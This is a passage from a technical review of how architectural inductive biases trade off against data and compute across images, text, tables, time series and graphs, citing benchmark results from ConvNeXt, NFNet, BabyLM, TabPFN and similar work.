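Mixer still splits the image into patches and applies the same MLP to each. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) drops this structure and uses a plain MLP that reads the whole image as one list of numbers. After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and then fine-tuning, the model reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 82% on CIFAR-100 and 58% on ImageNet with corrected labels. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that enough scale overcomes a bad inductive bias.

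For CIFAR-10 that seems right, though a small ResNet can reach about 95% from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images alone, so the MLP needed millions of extra images to make up for its lack of convolution. The ImageNet result doesn't support the conclusion. Scores on the corrected labels are usually several points higher than scores on the original ones (ViT-B/16 with SAM gets 85.2% instead of 79.9%), and the MLP was still more than 25 points behind transformers trained on a tenth as many images. Low resolution accounts for part of the gap.

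The experiments took little compute because an MLP needs few operations per image, and they all ran on a single GPU. But MLPs need many training images. Bachmann and colleagues found that, as compute grows, MLPs do best when more of it goes to extra training images, and less to extra weights, than earlier work had found best for other architectures.

### Does training supply the missing symmetry?

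One explanation for these results is that a weakly structured network learns the symmetry built into convolution. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured this symmetry in 410 trained image classifiers by the rate at which the output changes when the image begins to shift, rotate or shear. A perfectly invariant classifier scores zero.

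More accurate models had less translation equivariance error, and convolutional networks, transformers and Mixers with the same accuracy did not differ significantly. Bigger models, more data and better training recipes all reduced the error, often by more than an architectural change designed to reduce it. Convolutional networks have no clear advantage because shrinking the feature maps and applying nonlinear functions both cause aliasing, which breaks the symmetry. The nonlinear functions in transformers cause aliasing too.

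In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) examined the networks' intermediate layers as well as their final output, and got a more mixed result. The intermediate layers of their convolutional networks were more equivariant than those of their Vision Transformers. So a transformer's output can have the right symmetry without every layer having it. They compared only six large models, whereas Gruver and colleagues compared hundreds.

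Learned equivariance also has limits. Gruver and colleagues found that all the models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on unfamiliar ones such as pictures of tissue samples. This was as true of convolutional networks as of transformers. Building in a symmetry can still win when the symmetry is exact. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, a large pre-trained transformer had an error rate of 1.14% after fine-tuning. That beat several networks designed for rotation, but the best of those had an error rate of 0.68%.

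### Better convolutional networks

All the comparisons so far that favour transformers at large scale used convolutional networks designed before 2020. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) asked how good a convolutional network could be with as much engineering work as transformers had received. They began with a ResNet-50 that scored 76.1% on ImageNet. Changing only the training recipe, to one close to DeiT's, raised its accuracy to 78.8%.

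"A ConvNet for the 2020s" then changed the network's design one step at a time, copying choices from Swin, a transformer whose attention works within small windows. It cut the image into patches at the start, used bigger filters that each handle one channel, and removed most of the nonlinear functions and normalisation layers. The finished network, ConvNeXt, has no attention and reached 82.0% accuracy, against 81.3% for a Swin that uses the same amount of computation. The total gain was 5.9 points, of which 2.7 came from the training recipe and 0.7 from removing nonlinear functions, and neither of these changes how the network treats space.

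Even after pre-training on 14 million images, ConvNeXt models matched or slightly outperformed Swin models of the same size, and the largest ConvNeXt reached 87.8% on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues also built a ConvNeXt with the same overall layout as a plain ViT. At three sizes, the two scored within 0.2 points of each other on ImageNet. ViT's advantage over ResNets therefore came partly from newer engineering.

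It was still possible that transformers would pull ahead on billions of images. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) tested this by pre-training NFNets, convolutional networks from 2021, on JFT-4B, a collection of about 4 billion labelled images. The training runs used between 400 and 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours, and the loss on held-out images fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as compute increased. The team then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet and compared them with published results for transformers pre-trained on 3 billion images.

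| Network | Type | Pre-training, TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' compute by timing them on the newer chips. The comparison is imperfect because their NFNets were optimised for TPU-v4 and do less well on other hardware, the two families saw different numbers of images, and nobody trained an NFNet with the compute that ViT-G/14 used. A harder test might also reveal differences between models whose ImageNet scores are this close. Even so, these results show no sign of a crossover in either direction.

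### Which bitter lesson?

Smith and colleagues write that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data matter most to the performance of a sensibly designed model. Their result supports the third of the three claims that people take from Sutton's essay, that architecture hardly matters when compute and data are equal. It doesn't support the other two. If either were true, the weakly structured transformer should have been ahead after billions of images, but it was level with the convolutional network. The result also doesn't support Sutton's advice against building in symmetries, because convolution did no visible harm at any size they tried.

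The architecture claim depends on what "sensibly designed" means. Smith and colleagues define it in a footnote as expressive enough and with stable gradients, which is too broad. Bachmann and colleagues' MLP meets that definition, because its skip connections and normalisation layers keep gradients stable and a wide MLP can represent whatever a convolutional network can. Yet it was far behind on ImageNet after 12 million images. The claim holds for the range from ConvNeXt to ViT, all of which share weights across the image, but fails outside that range at every amount of data tried so far.

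The curves of convolutional networks and transformers did not cross a second time, most likely because convolution's error floor for photographs is no higher than attention's, or so little higher that the difference doesn't show with 4 billion images.

Most of the largest vision models since 2023 have nevertheless been transformers. One reason, which Smith and colleagues mention, is that the same components work for text, images and other kinds of input. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, is a transformer with 6.7 billion weights, trained without labels on 1.7 billion images. Meta also distilled it into smaller transformers and ConvNeXts, so the convolutional network was the student, whereas in DeiT it was the teacher. At similar sizes, the ConvNeXts came within about a point of the transformers at classifying ImageNet images but were several points behind at labelling every pixel. The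 comparison favours the transformers because they share their teacher's architecture. It also covers only ConvNeXts of up to about 200 million weights.

The 2026 radiology study, in which only transformers consistently improved with size, is the best recent evidence that they scale differently from convolutional networks. It trained its networks without labels, while Smith and colleagues trained theirs with labels, so both results may be right. Sutton's essay still frames the debate, and CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, held a workshop on bitter lessons in computer vision in 2026. The choice is easier for someone with a hundred thousand labelled photographs and no pre-trained network, because on a tenth of ImageNet every network with some convolution, whether built in permanently or only as a starting point, beat the plain transformer trained on the same images. The gap was 6.5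 points in the closest comparison and usually more than ten.

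## 2021 to 2026: attention against simpler sequence models when text is scarce

Attention has a weaker inductive bias than convolution for images, but a stronger one than an MLP for text. It suits problems where each answer depends on a few tokens that may be anywhere in the input. On such problems, a transformer can learn from far fewer examples than an MLP. The transformer's advantage over recurrent networks is much less clear when the corpus is small.

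### Finding a few relevant inputs among many

Suppose each input is a string of $T$ random bits, and the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1. The learner doesn't know which three. With 100 bits there are 161,700 choices, and each label supplies at most one bit of information, so any learner needs at least 18 examples to identify the right three. With 10,000 bits there are about 167 billion choices, but the minimum rises only to 38 because it grows with the logarithm of $T$.

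Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, proved that the number of training examples needed by a transformer layer with weights of limited size also grows with the logarithm of the sequence length $T$. A single attention head can put nearly all its attention on the relevant positions, and a small MLP can then compute the answer from the head's output. For an arbitrary rule about $s$ bits, the MLP may need about $2^s$ weights, so this is practical only when $s$ is small.

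The proof counts how many noticeably different functions such a layer can compute, since a learner with more candidates needs more examples to choose among them. Two properties keep the count small. The head applies the same scoring rule to every token, so $m$ examples of $T$ tokens act like $mT$ test points for one rule. And because the attention weights sum to one, a small change in the scores changes the output in proportion to the largest change in any single score, and not to the sum of the changes over all $T$ tokens. Leaving out smaller factors, the gap between the error on the training set and the error on new data is at most about

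$$\sqrt{C\,\log(mT)/m}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the weights and of the token vectors, but not on $T$.

An MLP has no such economy, as Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, proved for a lookup task. Each input consists of $T$ vectors of $d$ random numbers, together with the index of one vector, and the answer is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in that vector. After $n$ training examples, the MLP's squared error is at least

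$$1 - \frac{n}{Td}$$

where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Training with a penalty on large weights builds the first layer out of the training inputs, so after $n$ examples the network responds to only $n$ of the $Td$ directions in which the inputs can vary. Making the network wider doesn't help, because the bound holds for unlimited width.

With $d = 10$, the MLP needs at least 1,000 examples to remove the error when $T = 100$, and at least 100,000 when $T = 10{,}000$. The transformer's requirement depends on $T$ only through $\log T$, so the same increase in length doubles it, or quadruples it if it grows with the square of the logarithm.

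Edelman and colleagues tested the prediction by training one-layer transformers on the three-bit rule, with $T$ between 100 and 800. The number of examples needed for more than half of 50 runs to exceed 99% accuracy on new cases grew more slowly than $T$. At $T = 400$, for instance, a run with 100 examples overfitted and a run with 200 learned the rule. All the runs fitted their training sets perfectly, but the ones that failed did so with a wrong rule.

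### When the saving disappears

The saving depends on the answer involving few inputs. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer generally needs at least as many heads as there are relevant tokens. With too few heads it can't learn the task even from unlimited data, so the number of heads is a hard bias. Averaging the relevant tokens is an exception that needs only one head. Edelman and colleagues' bound also assumes that position embeddings are fixed or tightly limited. If training can set them freely, the bound can grow in proportion to $T$. They still found slow growth in experiments with trained embeddings.

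Training also has to find the relevant inputs. Suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. Identifying the bits takes the same amount of information as before, but no single bit or pair of bits is now correlated with the label, so gradient descent gets no useful signal until it finds all three. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on 2,048 fresh examples at each of 10,000 steps, about 20 million in all. The transformers learned the rule at lengths of 10 to 20 but never at lengths above 50, although around 20 examples would contain enough information to identify the bits.

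Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, proved that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer on a lookup task, averaging the few tokens that a query names. An MLP needs on the order of $Td$ units in its first layer even to represent this function. Their proof assumes unlimited data. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues work out how many examples are needed, but assume that training finds the best weights. Neither result shows how many examples a transformer needs when it is trained by gradient descent.

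A recurrent network falls between the two. It carries a fixed-size summary from each token to the next. If every output needs the same token, the summary only has to hold that token, and the number of examples the network needs barely depends on $T$. If each output needs a different token, the summary has to hold all of them, and Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed then grows as a power of $T$. How often outputs need different tokens in real text is an empirical question.

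### Recurrent and convolutional networks on real text

A recurrent network did about as well as a transformer on a small corpus of 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents said to their children. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, trained LSTMs on this corpus and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step (lower is better). Their standard LSTM averaged 19.75 over 40 runs. The best earlier result, from a transformer, was 19.69, and a model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 24.4.

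Architectures that nearly tie, as these do, can differ more as they grow. Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures in a setting limited by compute rather than text. The table gives the loss on held-out text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. The models range from about 20 million weights to between 2 and 3 billion.

| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
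|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Transformer with a mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, a blend of attention and convolution designed by automated search, slightly outperformed the ordinary transformer at the smallest size but did worse at every larger size. The convolutional network, in which each token interacts only with its neighbours, did almost as well as the transformer at the smallest size and much worse at the largest. The mixture of softmaxes, a more elaborate output layer, lowered the transformer's loss at every size, although its XL version used 1.75 times as much compute.

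Even where the losses were close, the convolutional network did worse than the transformer on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after fine-tuning. The gap was 5.6 points at the tiny size and 17.4 at the XL size. Tay and colleagues attribute such gaps to questions that require comparing one passage with another, which convolutions do poorly. That fits the theorems, since matching distant words is the kind of lookup that attention does well.

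### A prior in the starting weights

McCoy and Griffiths ran their LSTM experiment to test another way of giving a network a prior. They wanted to combine a neural network's flexibility with the strong preferences of a Bayesian model, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis before it sees any data. Architecture can express only some preferences, so they put the prior into the network's starting weights.

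First they wrote a probabilistic model that generates artificial languages by combining a few operations, such as "one or more copies of". The model generates languages with short descriptions more often. In one language, every string is an A, then one or more Cs, then either an F or a B. Next they sampled many languages and trained a copy of the LSTM on strings from each one. They tested the copy on new strings from the same language and used its errors to adjust the original's starting weights, so that the next copy would learn better. The final model is an ordinary LSTM whose starting weights help it learn languages of this kind. Later training can move the weights anywhere, so the prior is soft.

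They tested the network on 56 unseen artificial languages. It learned nearly as efficiently as a symbolic Bayesian program, while an LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the program to reach a given level. The program took up to seven days to learn one language, and the network took at most two and a half minutes. The network could also handle the 8.5 million words of English, which the program could not. The table shows how much the prior helped at three corpus sizes.

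| Words of English | Hidden units | Perplexity, random start | Perplexity, distilled prior | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 270,000 | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 | 11% |
| about 4.25 million | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 3% |
| 8.5 million | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 | 0.4% |

The benefit shrank as the corpus grew, as one expects of a soft prior, though the smallest corpus in the table was also paired with a much smaller network. Large networks trained on very little English gained almost nothing. McCoy and Griffiths think the network needs some English to adapt a prior learned from vocabularies of ten symbols or fewer, and that a larger network needs more because it has more weights to adapt. The prior did help the largest network with sentences containing many nested phrases, which resemble the repetition in the artificial languages. The method worked less well for transformers, probably because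 they handle some of these formal patterns worse than LSTMs do.

### BabyLM: 10 or 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge tested many more ideas on the same scale. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while large language models train on trillions. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results of the first round, held in 2023. Entrants trained a model on a fixed corpus of 100 million words, or on a tenth of it, and could go through the text as often as they liked. The corpus was mostly transcribed speech and text suitable for children. A third track let entrants add unlimited non-language data, such as images or music, to the 100 million words.

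The organisers tested whether models scored grammatical sentences higher than ungrammatical ones and how well they did on language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning. They had first tried in-context learning, but their own baselines often did no better than guessing. In the second round, analysed in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024), entrants could choose their own text within the word limits. The tests also changed, so scores from the two rounds are not comparable.

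| Round | Words | Winner | Winner's score | Organisers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | ELC-BERT | 74 | 60 |
| 2023 | 10 million | ELC-BERT | 66 | 50 |
| 2024 | 100 million | GPT-BERT | 75.7 | 64.8 |
| 2024 | 10 million | GPT-BERT | 70.4 | 61.6 |

Both winners are transformers based on an earlier design, LTG-BERT, which combines several known improvements to attention, normalisation and the starting weights. In ELC-BERT, each layer also receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. GPT-BERT changed the training objective as well, combining two that some models use separately. About one batch in eight trained it to predict the next word, and the rest trained it to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

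ELC-BERT scored 74, against 71 for Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights and had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The lead comes entirely from one test, which counts for 20% of the total and measures inductive bias directly. In one part of it, the organisers fine-tuned each model on sentences that get the same labels from a grammatical rule, such as "contains an adjective", and a superficial one, such as "contains the word *the*". They then used sentences for which the two rules give different labels to see which rule the model had learned. A score of 1 means that it always chose the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always chose the superficial one. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. Earlier work had found that models of a similar type needed more than a billion words before they favoured grammatical rules.

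ELC-BERT achieved this with a lot of computation, making over 450 passes through the 100 million words and over 2,000 passes in the smaller track. The winner of the third track, Contextualizer, used augmentation instead. It joined chunks of text from different contexts, 40 times over, to produce as many training samples as a corpus of 4 billion words would. That worked better than 40 passes through the original samples.

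For the second round, Mueller and colleagues used a regression on the 64 submitted models to estimate how each kind of idea affected scores. A new training objective was associated with a gain of 4.5 points, a custom dataset with 4.8, and a change to the architecture with 3.5. More training compute was also associated with higher scores, while attempts to build in human linguistic biases were associated with a loss of 7.3 points. Curriculum learning, which orders the training text from easy to hard, was the most popular idea in both rounds and mostly failed. These estimates don't come from controlled experiments, since each team chose its own methods and budget. Still, even Sutton expects built-in knowledge to help in the short term, and here the linguistic knowledge researchers built in seems to have hurt on a corpus of 100 million words or less.

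After controlling for compute, Mueller and colleagues found no family of architectures significantly better than the others. The best recurrent entries used HGRN, which has elaborate gates that control what it forgets. HGRN and DeBERTa, a transformer, had the highest average scores, though the best single entries were LTG-BERT models. These results don't measure in-context learning, in which recurrent networks have often done worse than transformers. No architecture learned much about the world from so little text. The best model scored 58.4% on a test of everyday knowledge where guessing gives 50%.

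### Repeating text, and how much is left

The BabyLM winners reused their text hundreds of times. How much a model can gain from this was the subject of *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. They trained a large set of models on repeated text and found that repetition helps, with diminishing returns. They described this by converting $U$ unique tokens, seen $E$ times, into an equivalent amount $D'$ of fresh text:

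$$D' = U + U R\,\bigl(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R}\bigr)$$

The constant $R$ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. If $R$ is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, ten passes 7.8 times, and forty passes 14.9 times. The total never exceeds $1 + R = 16$ times, so compute can replace data only up to that limit. Muennighoff and colleagues were able to scale about twice as far by adding computer code to the training text.

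The ceiling depends on what the model learns from each pass. A model that predicts the next word has the same task every time it sees a passage, whereas a model that fills in randomly hidden words has a new task each time. That may explain why ELC-BERT, which learned by filling in hidden words, could use 2,000 passes. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applied the formula to diffusion language models, which also learn by restoring hidden words, and found that they benefit more from repeated text than next-word predictors do.

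NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest from early 2026, tests how far compute can make up for limited data. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that within a few weeks an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion weights each, 18 billion in total, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, which lowers the variance that Geman and colleagues had said only more data could reduce. Under a common rule for efficient training, about 20 tokens per weight, this corpus would be matched with a single model of 5 million weights. Neither the larger size nor the averaging relies on knowledge of language.

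Companies that train the largest models have begun to face the same limit. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training sets with the total stock of public human-written text. If the trend continues, they expect the largest training sets to be about as big as that stock between 2026 and 2032. They suggest synthetic data, transfer from fields with more data and more efficient learning as ways to continue after that.

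Repeating text would reduce error only modestly. If $R$ is 15, a company that repeated all public text indefinitely would have the equivalent of 16 times as much text. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, which is within the range Hestness and colleagues measured, that would remove about a quarter of the error that more text could remove.

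## 2022 to 2026: tables and time series, where simple models win and learned priors catch up

Most tables of data are small, and a hospital can't enlarge its records by downloading more data from the internet. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, found that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a site for sharing tables, had fewer than 10,000 rows. On small sets of photographs, networks with built-in convolution beat those without it, but neural networks specially designed for tables and time series lost to much simpler models because their designs didn't match the data.

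### Trees against neural networks

A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about one column at a time, such as whether a customer is over 40, and gives the same prediction for every row that ends up in the same group. Practitioners combine many trees. A random forest averages the predictions of trees trained on random samples of the data. Gradient boosting, of which XGBoost is a popular version, adds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

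By 2022 there were many neural networks for tables, and most of the papers introducing them reported that they matched or beat tree-based models. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, tested this on 45 datasets from various fields. They kept only tables with columns of different kinds and roughly 3,000 rows or more, dropped those that a simple linear model could handle, and capped training sets at 10,000 rows. They compared three kinds of tree ensemble with an MLP, a ResNet (here an MLP with skip connections) and two transformers for tables. For each method, they tried about 400 random hyperparameter settings per dataset.

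The tree-based models beat the neural networks at every tuning budget, and by a wider margin when the comparison included computing time. Most of the gap remained on tables with only numerical columns, so categorical columns, which many people had blamed, explained only part of it.

Grinsztajn and colleagues then altered the datasets to see what changed the gap. They first smoothed the training labels, replacing each one with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows. Light smoothing cut the trees' accuracy markedly but barely affected the neural networks, so the networks had not been learning the fine detail that smoothing removes. With only the two most important columns of an electricity price dataset, a random forest reached 85% accuracy and an MLP 80%. The forest had learned abrupt changes along the date column. A tree can represent a sudden jump with one split, while neural networks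 tend to learn smooth functions.

The second test concerned useless columns. Boosted trees lost little accuracy on these tables when half the columns were removed. Deleting the least important columns narrowed the gap between the ResNet and the other models, including the transformer, and adding columns of random noise widened it.

The third test rotated the data, replacing each column with a weighted mixture of all the columns. The rotated table contains the same information, and the ResNet's accuracy did not change. The other models got worse, and the trees fell below the neural networks.

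The rotation result links tables to the proof by Li and colleagues, in which a fully connected network gained nothing from each input number being a separate pixel. A column in a table is usually a separate fact, such as age or weight. An MLP has no built-in bias toward age over a mixture such as 0.6 times age minus 0.8 times weight, so it has to learn from the examples which directions matter. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that the number of examples a rotation-invariant learner needs can grow at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. A tree tries the columns one at a time and usually skips the useless ones. Its bias toward single columns is soft, since enough splits can approximate a slanted boundary, but doing so takes more data.

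When Grinsztajn and colleagues raised the limit from 10,000 to 50,000 rows, the gap between networks and trees shrank in most cases. Only 14 of their tasks had enough rows for this comparison, and they left a rigorous study to others.

### A weighted sum against transformers

In forecasting, the simple model was simpler still. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, predicted the next $T$ values of a series from the last $L$ values with one matrix of weights:

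$$\hat{x}_{\text{future}} = W\,x_{\text{past}}$$

With $L = 336$ and $T = 96$, the matrix has 32,256 weights, and the model uses the same weights for every series in a dataset. If electricity use repeats every day, the model can forecast it by putting a weight of 1 on the value 24 hours earlier. The model has a hard bias because it can compute only weighted sums. Zeng and colleagues suspected that long-range forecasting works only for series with a clear trend or cycle, which a weighted sum can capture. They also tried one variant that handles the trend separately and another that subtracts the latest value first and adds it back at the end.

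They compared these models with five transformers designed for forecasting on nine standard datasets, which range from 966 weeks of flu reports to 69,680 readings from electrical transformers. The table shows mean squared errors for forecasts of 96 steps. FEDformer had the lowest error of the five transformers on every dataset shown.

| Dataset | Best linear model | Best transformer | Repeat the last value |
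|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |
| Transformer temperature, hourly | 0.374 | 0.376 | 1.295 |

Across the datasets, the linear models mostly cut the error by 20 to 50%. On exchange rates, even repeating the last value beat every transformer.

Zeng and colleagues gave the linear models 336 past values and the transformers 96, because longer inputs helped the linear models but did not help most transformers. The input length does affect the results. When the plain linear model also got 96 values, its error on the hourly temperature data was 0.400, slightly worse than FEDformer's 0.376. On exchange rates its error was still much lower, at 0.084 against 0.148.

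One reason the transformers did poorly is that attention is insensitive to the order of its inputs. Zeng and colleagues shuffled the past values at random before making forecasts. On exchange rates, the linear model's error rose by 27%, while the errors of three transformers changed by about 0.1%, so those transformers were hardly using the order. On the temperature data, the error rose by 73% for FEDformer, which has tools from classical time-series analysis built in, but by only 2% for Informer, which does not. Replacing Informer's parts step by step with linear layers lowered its error on that dataset from 0.865 to 0.400.

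Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the transformers lacked data. They cut the traffic training set from about 12,300 hours to 8,760, and seven of the eight errors they measured went down. They concluded that the amount of data did not limit these models. However, their test covered a very small range of dataset sizes compared with the image experiments, where crossovers appeared only when datasets grew tenfold or more.

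Linear models became a standard baseline that later transformers had to beat, according to *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024). *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022) introduced a transformer that used stretches of consecutive values as tokens, much as ViT uses image patches, and handled each series separately. It outperformed the other baselines and, unlike earlier transformers, benefited from longer inputs. The linear models already handled each series separately, so part of the improvement came from adopting their assumptions.

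*SAMformer* (Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) changed the training instead. On a toy problem whose true answer is linear, it showed that a transformer can represent the answer but fails to learn it, and traced the failure to attention. The researchers then trained a shallow transformer with SAM, the optimiser that had also moved the crossover for images, and it beat the best earlier methods on the commonly used datasets. As with d'Ascoli and colleagues' converted networks, the model could represent a good solution that ordinary training did not find.

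### Structure that the network should ignore

A graph neural network processes objects with links between them, such as atoms joined by bonds. Each layer updates a node from its own features and those of its neighbours $N(i)$:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Bigl(W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j + b\Bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. If $W_2$ is zero, the network ignores the links, so the assumption that links matter is a soft bias that training could remove. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, tested whether training does remove it. They made graphs in which the label depended only on the sum of the nodes' features, and drew the links at random. A network that received the links reached 94.5% accuracy, and the same network without them reached 97.5%.

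Their results on 11 real datasets suggest that this mistake does the most harm when data is scarce. A standard graph network did worse than a model without links on all five datasets with up to 1,500 graphs, by 0.4 to 6 points, although three of those differences were within the error bars. It did better than the model without links on five of the six larger datasets, by 2.3 to 8.7 points. The datasets also differ in how informative their links are, so this is weaker evidence than a learning curve on a single dataset would be.

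More data doesn't always correct a wrong soft prior. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues studied a simple linear graph network that applies weights $W_1$ to each node's own features and $W_2$ to the sum of its neighbours' features. They proved that when every node in the training graphs has the same number of neighbours $r$, the network ends training with $W_2 = r W_1$, even with unlimited data. On such graphs the sum over neighbours carries the same information as the sum over nodes, so the network can fit the training data without learning to ignore the links. The error appears only on graphs of another shape. For example, if a network trained with $r = 5$ is given a star of 20 nodes, where one central node is linked to all the others, the centre gets a relative weight of $1 + 5 \times 19 = 96$ and each outer node $1 + 5 \times 1 = 6$, although the right answer weights them equally. In their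 experiment, accuracy was 76% on stars and 100% on graphs where every node had 10 neighbours.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend always training a version without the links as well. This is good advice for anyone unsure of a prior, but it requires extra training and enough data to tell which version is better.

### Learning the prior from synthetic tables

A network can acquire a prior by training on many other problems, instead of having one chosen by hand. McCoy and Griffiths did this for grammar by sampling artificial languages. Hollmann and colleagues did it for tables with TabPFN, a transformer that learns how to learn from tables before it is used on a real one.

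The first step is to generate synthetic tables. For each table, a program draws a random number of rows and columns and a random network of causes and effects. It feeds random noise in at the top of the network. Each link transforms the values it receives with a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts numbers into categories, then adds more noise. The program picks some points in the network as columns and one as the label. Columns from parts of the network with no connection to the label are useless for predicting it. The program may also distort the columns or round their values, and it leaves some cells empty.

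In the second step, the transformer trains on about 100 million of these tables. It receives all the rows of a table but only some of the labels, and has to predict the rest. Because every table follows a different rule, the transformer has to learn a method for finding rules instead of memorising them. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards and happens only once.

In the third step, a user gives the transformer the labelled rows of a real table and new rows without labels. The transformer predicts the missing labels in one pass, by in-context learning.

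The procedure approximates a Bayesian prediction. Write $S$ for the labelled rows and $h$ for a rule that could have produced them:

$$p(y \mid x, S) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid S)$$

The prediction averages over all the rules, giving more weight to those that fit the rows and that were likely beforehand. The generator implicitly sets how likely each rule is beforehand by how often it produces each kind of table. Suppose the next row is labelled "yes" in 70% of the synthetic tables whose labelled rows look like yours. The transformer minimizes its training loss by predicting a 70% chance of "yes", which is the Bayesian answer.

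Some of the structure is still in the architecture. Each cell has its own vector, and attention works first along the row and then down the column, so the order of rows and columns makes no difference. But most of the human knowledge is in the generator. Its decision trees and step functions produce the irregular rules that Grinsztajn and colleagues found networks struggled with, and training on its unconnected columns teaches the transformer to ignore useless ones. As in self-play, each new example requires only computation. Sutton's objection to synthetic data concerns agents that have to cope with the whole world, which is much harder to imitate than a table with a few dozen columns.

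### What TabPFN can and can't do

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which makes differences look bigger than they are in raw accuracy. On classification, untuned TabPFN averaged 0.939 and took 2.8 seconds per dataset. CatBoost, the strongest tree-based method, averaged 0.752 untuned and 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. The gap was smaller on regression, where TabPFN averaged 0.923 and tuned CatBoost averaged 0.875.

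TabPFN also won on Grinsztajn and colleagues' benchmark. With half the training rows, it did as well as untuned CatBoost did with all of them, so the learned prior helped about as much as doubling the data. But it was much slower at prediction. With 10,000 rows and 10 columns, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to predict one new row, compared with 0.0002 for CatBoost. Hollmann and colleagues still recommended trees for larger tables and for regression with very irregular rules.

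Later versions raised the limits. The table follows Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report from the company that develops the model.

| Version | Year | Rows | Columns | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 |
| 2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 |
| 2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 |
| 3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 58 |
| 3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 |

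The limit for version 2.5 was only 50,000 rows at its release, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025).

*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) compared three pre-trained table models with eight tuned conventional methods on 142 datasets. The pre-trained models were clearly better on half of the datasets, and at least one matched the best conventional method on another 20%. They dominated on small tables and were competitive up to 100,000 rows. On the 22 larger datasets, tuned trees and MLPs beat all of them, including TabPFN-3, which can handle tables of that size. The pre-trained models also did worse when the new rows came from a group missing from the training data, such as another hospital. In a regression on several dataset properties, only large size and unseen groups made a significant difference.

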